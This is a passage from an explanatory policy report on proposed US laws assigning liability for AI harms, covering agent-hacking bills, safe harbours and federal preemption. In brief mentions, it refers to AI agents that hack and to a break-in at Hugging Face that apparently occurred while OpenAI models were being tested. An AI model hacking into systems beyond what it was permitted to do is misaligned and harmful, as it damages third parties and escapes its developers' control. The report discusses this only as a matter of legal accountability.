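Hawley has a second bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, that deals only with hacking by AI agents. Roll Call says it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. According to a Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

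That standard for developers is closer to negligence than to recklessness, and would make the Hugging Face case much easier. OpenAI clearly knew that its models could hack, so the dispute would be about whether it had isolated the test well enough. Criminal punishment is harder to justify for ordinary carelessness than for recklessness. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee that the need to prove intent can limit hacking laws, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He also said that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could already hold companies accountable.

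Representative Lori Trahan released her own draft bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That could help bystanders in particular. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

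### Bills that would protect developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from certain lawsuits when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its main design specifications and a model card, which describes what the model can and cannot do. The professional would remain responsible for checking the model's output. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) quotes Lummis's argument that current rules expose developers to legal risk "even when their tools are used responsibly".

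The RISE Act's immunity would reassure a developer that might otherwise stop selling to clinics after one expensive lawsuit, but it could leave a patient with nobody to sue. Suppose a model misreads one scan in 10,000, and no reasonable doctor would have noticed the mistake. The patient gets nothing, because the doctor was not negligent and the developer is immune. The Act would not protect the developer in the railway case, because a terrorist is not a licensed professional using AI in his practice.

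An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would free a frontier developer from liability for causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This is almost the reverse of the Future of Life Institute's bill, because it would remove the developer's ordinary liability for carelessness when the harm is catastrophic. OpenAI supported SB 3444 in the spring of 2026, but the bill does not appear to have become law.

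### The two broad federal drafts

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would make much of the state approach national. As in California, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. But the CAISI-licensed organisations that inspect each developer would judge whether its safeguards were good enough, as well as whether it had followed its own plan.

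The draft's maximum penalties are also much larger. Mollenkamp reports that fines could reach $1 million a day, so a developer that saved $50 million by omitting a required precaution could lose the full amount in 50 days. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the federal and state attorneys general. NetChoice, an industry group, worries that the audits could expose trade secrets. The larger dispute is about the draft's plan to override state law for three years.

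Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages from March 2026, combines safety tests with wider liability. Its rules for developers and deployers resemble those in the AI LEAD Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that a victim would not need to propose an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". The draft also covers financial harm, which might let the 100,000 shops in the payment-company example recover their lost income. It would repeal Section 230 after two years and fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in federal evaluations.

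| Law or bill | Who is covered? | Minimum harm | What leads to liability or a penalty? | Who can enforce it? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Failing to publish, report or follow a safety plan | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| **RAISE Act** | Much the same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | State attorney general | Signed; in force from January 2027 |
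| **Great American AI Act** | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Breaking publication, reporting or audit rules | Federal and state attorneys general | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| **Future of Life Institute bill** | Frontier developers | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion or major disruption | Causing the harm, without any need for fault | Victims and attorneys general | Model text, July 2026 |
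| **AI LEAD Act** | Developers and some deployers of any AI | None | A defect, missing warning or broken promise | Victims, federal and state attorneys general | Introduced September 2025 |
| **Hawley and Murphy bill** | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking damage or loss | Poor safeguards, or knowingly reckless use | Federal and state attorneys general | Announced October 2026 |
| **Blackburn draft** | Developers and some deployers | None for liability claims | Negligence, a defect or a broken promise | Victims and public authorities | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
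| **RISE Act** | Developers whose AI professionals use | None | Publishing design information brings immunity | Clients can still sue the professional | Introduced June 2025 |

The thresholds in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Great American AI Act define the risks developers must manage, so a developer can break those laws before anyone gets hurt.

Whether Hawley and Murphy have introduced their bill is slightly unclear. Roll Call called it "upcoming" on 1 October, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote later that day that the senators had introduced it. The CLAIM Act was a discussion draft in October. None of the federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

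### Should following the rules protect a developer from lawsuits?

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. A safe harbour would make it a complete defence. Supporters argue that juries looking back at a disaster tend to think any missing precaution was obvious. A safe harbour would also make costs more predictable for developers and insurers, and it can persuade companies to accept audits that the law does not require. An early version of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have given developers a defence to some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models.

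The main argument against a safe harbour is that the rules may be inadequate. Suppose a regulator overlooks the $50 million precaution in the running example. A developer rich enough to pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe would still take the precaution to avoid $100 million a year in expected liability. With a complete safe harbour, it would save $50 million by doing only what the regulator required, and the victims of a catastrophe would receive nothing.

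Medical device law suggests a sensible compromise, in which the companies that get the most legal protection have also faced the closest inspection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state claims over the design of devices that have been through the FDA's full approval process, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per device. But in 1996 the Court had let patients sue over a device that reached the market by a quicker route, which took the FDA about 20 hours on average.

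By that standard, SB 3444 gives developers far too much protection for what it requires of them. A developer could write its own plan, publish it and escape liability for hundreds of deaths without any outsider having judged whether the plan was good. The audits in the Great American AI Act would justify some protection, but twice-yearly checks of a technology nobody fully understands still provide much weaker evidence than a drug or device trial.

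Even thorough approval may not justify complete immunity. In 1995 Michigan barred most lawsuits over drugs that the FDA had approved. Unlike patients in other states, Michigan patients could not sue over the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Michigan repealed the law in 2023.

Legislators could instead protect compliant developers only from punitive damages. Victims would still receive compensation, and developers would avoid the least predictable awards. But this would rule out Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses, which he would impose even on careful developers. A developer that hid test results from the regulator or auditor should lose any such protection, since the safe harbour would otherwise reward companies for concealing what they know.

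### Would federal preemption remove tort claims?

Congress can override a state's safety rules without ending residents' right to sue under state law. The federal government alone regulates nuclear safety, for example, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this did not prevent a jury from awarding $10 million in punitive damages under state law over plutonium contamination.

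The wording of the Great American AI Act suggests a similar result. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws that apply generally or that deal with models after deployment. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, states that common-law remedies, including product liability claims, would survive. It also says the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. Mollenkamp notes that the draft does not distinguish federalizing from preemption, and DLA Piper thinks the draft could override all three laws.

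Courts have interpreted similar wording in favour of victims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued the maker of a boat motor after the propeller killed his wife. Federal law preempted any state "law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from the federal rules. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this phrase did not cover common-law claims, partly because Congress had expressly preserved them.

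But federal law can override common-law claims even when the statute preserves them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. Under the federal car-safety statute, complying with federal standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still rejected her claim 5–4, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices and a verdict requiring airbags would have interfered with that choice.

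The same could happen with AI under the Great American AI Act, which would let the Commerce Department issue minimum quality standards. If the department deliberately let developers choose between a filter and account monitoring, a developer that chose monitoring could argue that a jury cannot penalise it for lacking a filter. Congress could reduce this risk by stating that federal standards are only a minimum and that state courts may require more.

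State liability statutes are more vulnerable than the common law. If California adopted the Future of Life Institute's bill, developers could argue that its strict liability for frontier developers specifically regulates AI development. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, so this argument would be strongest for accidents in testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. California's lawsuit over that incident relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so it would probably survive.

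Preemption could also make ordinary tort claims harder to win. A victim can use a company's breach of a state safety law as evidence of carelessness, but probably not if federal law has displaced the state law. Victims could use breaches of the federal rules instead if those rules were at least as strict. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that the draft would turn the current minimum into a federal maximum and stop states from responding to new dangers.

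Other proposals would restrict lawsuits more directly. The RISE Act would replace state liability rules for AI that professionals use. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, which covered "liability" among other subjects, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If Congress did so without a clear exception for compensation claims, the railway families might lose their case before any court considered whether the developer had been careless.

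The Great American AI Act's preemption of state laws would end after three years, along with its audit and reporting requirements. The displaced state laws could then apply again, unless the states had repealed them. Developers would again face different rules in different states, and victims might have to argue about which rules applied when the developer trained, tested and released the model that harmed them.
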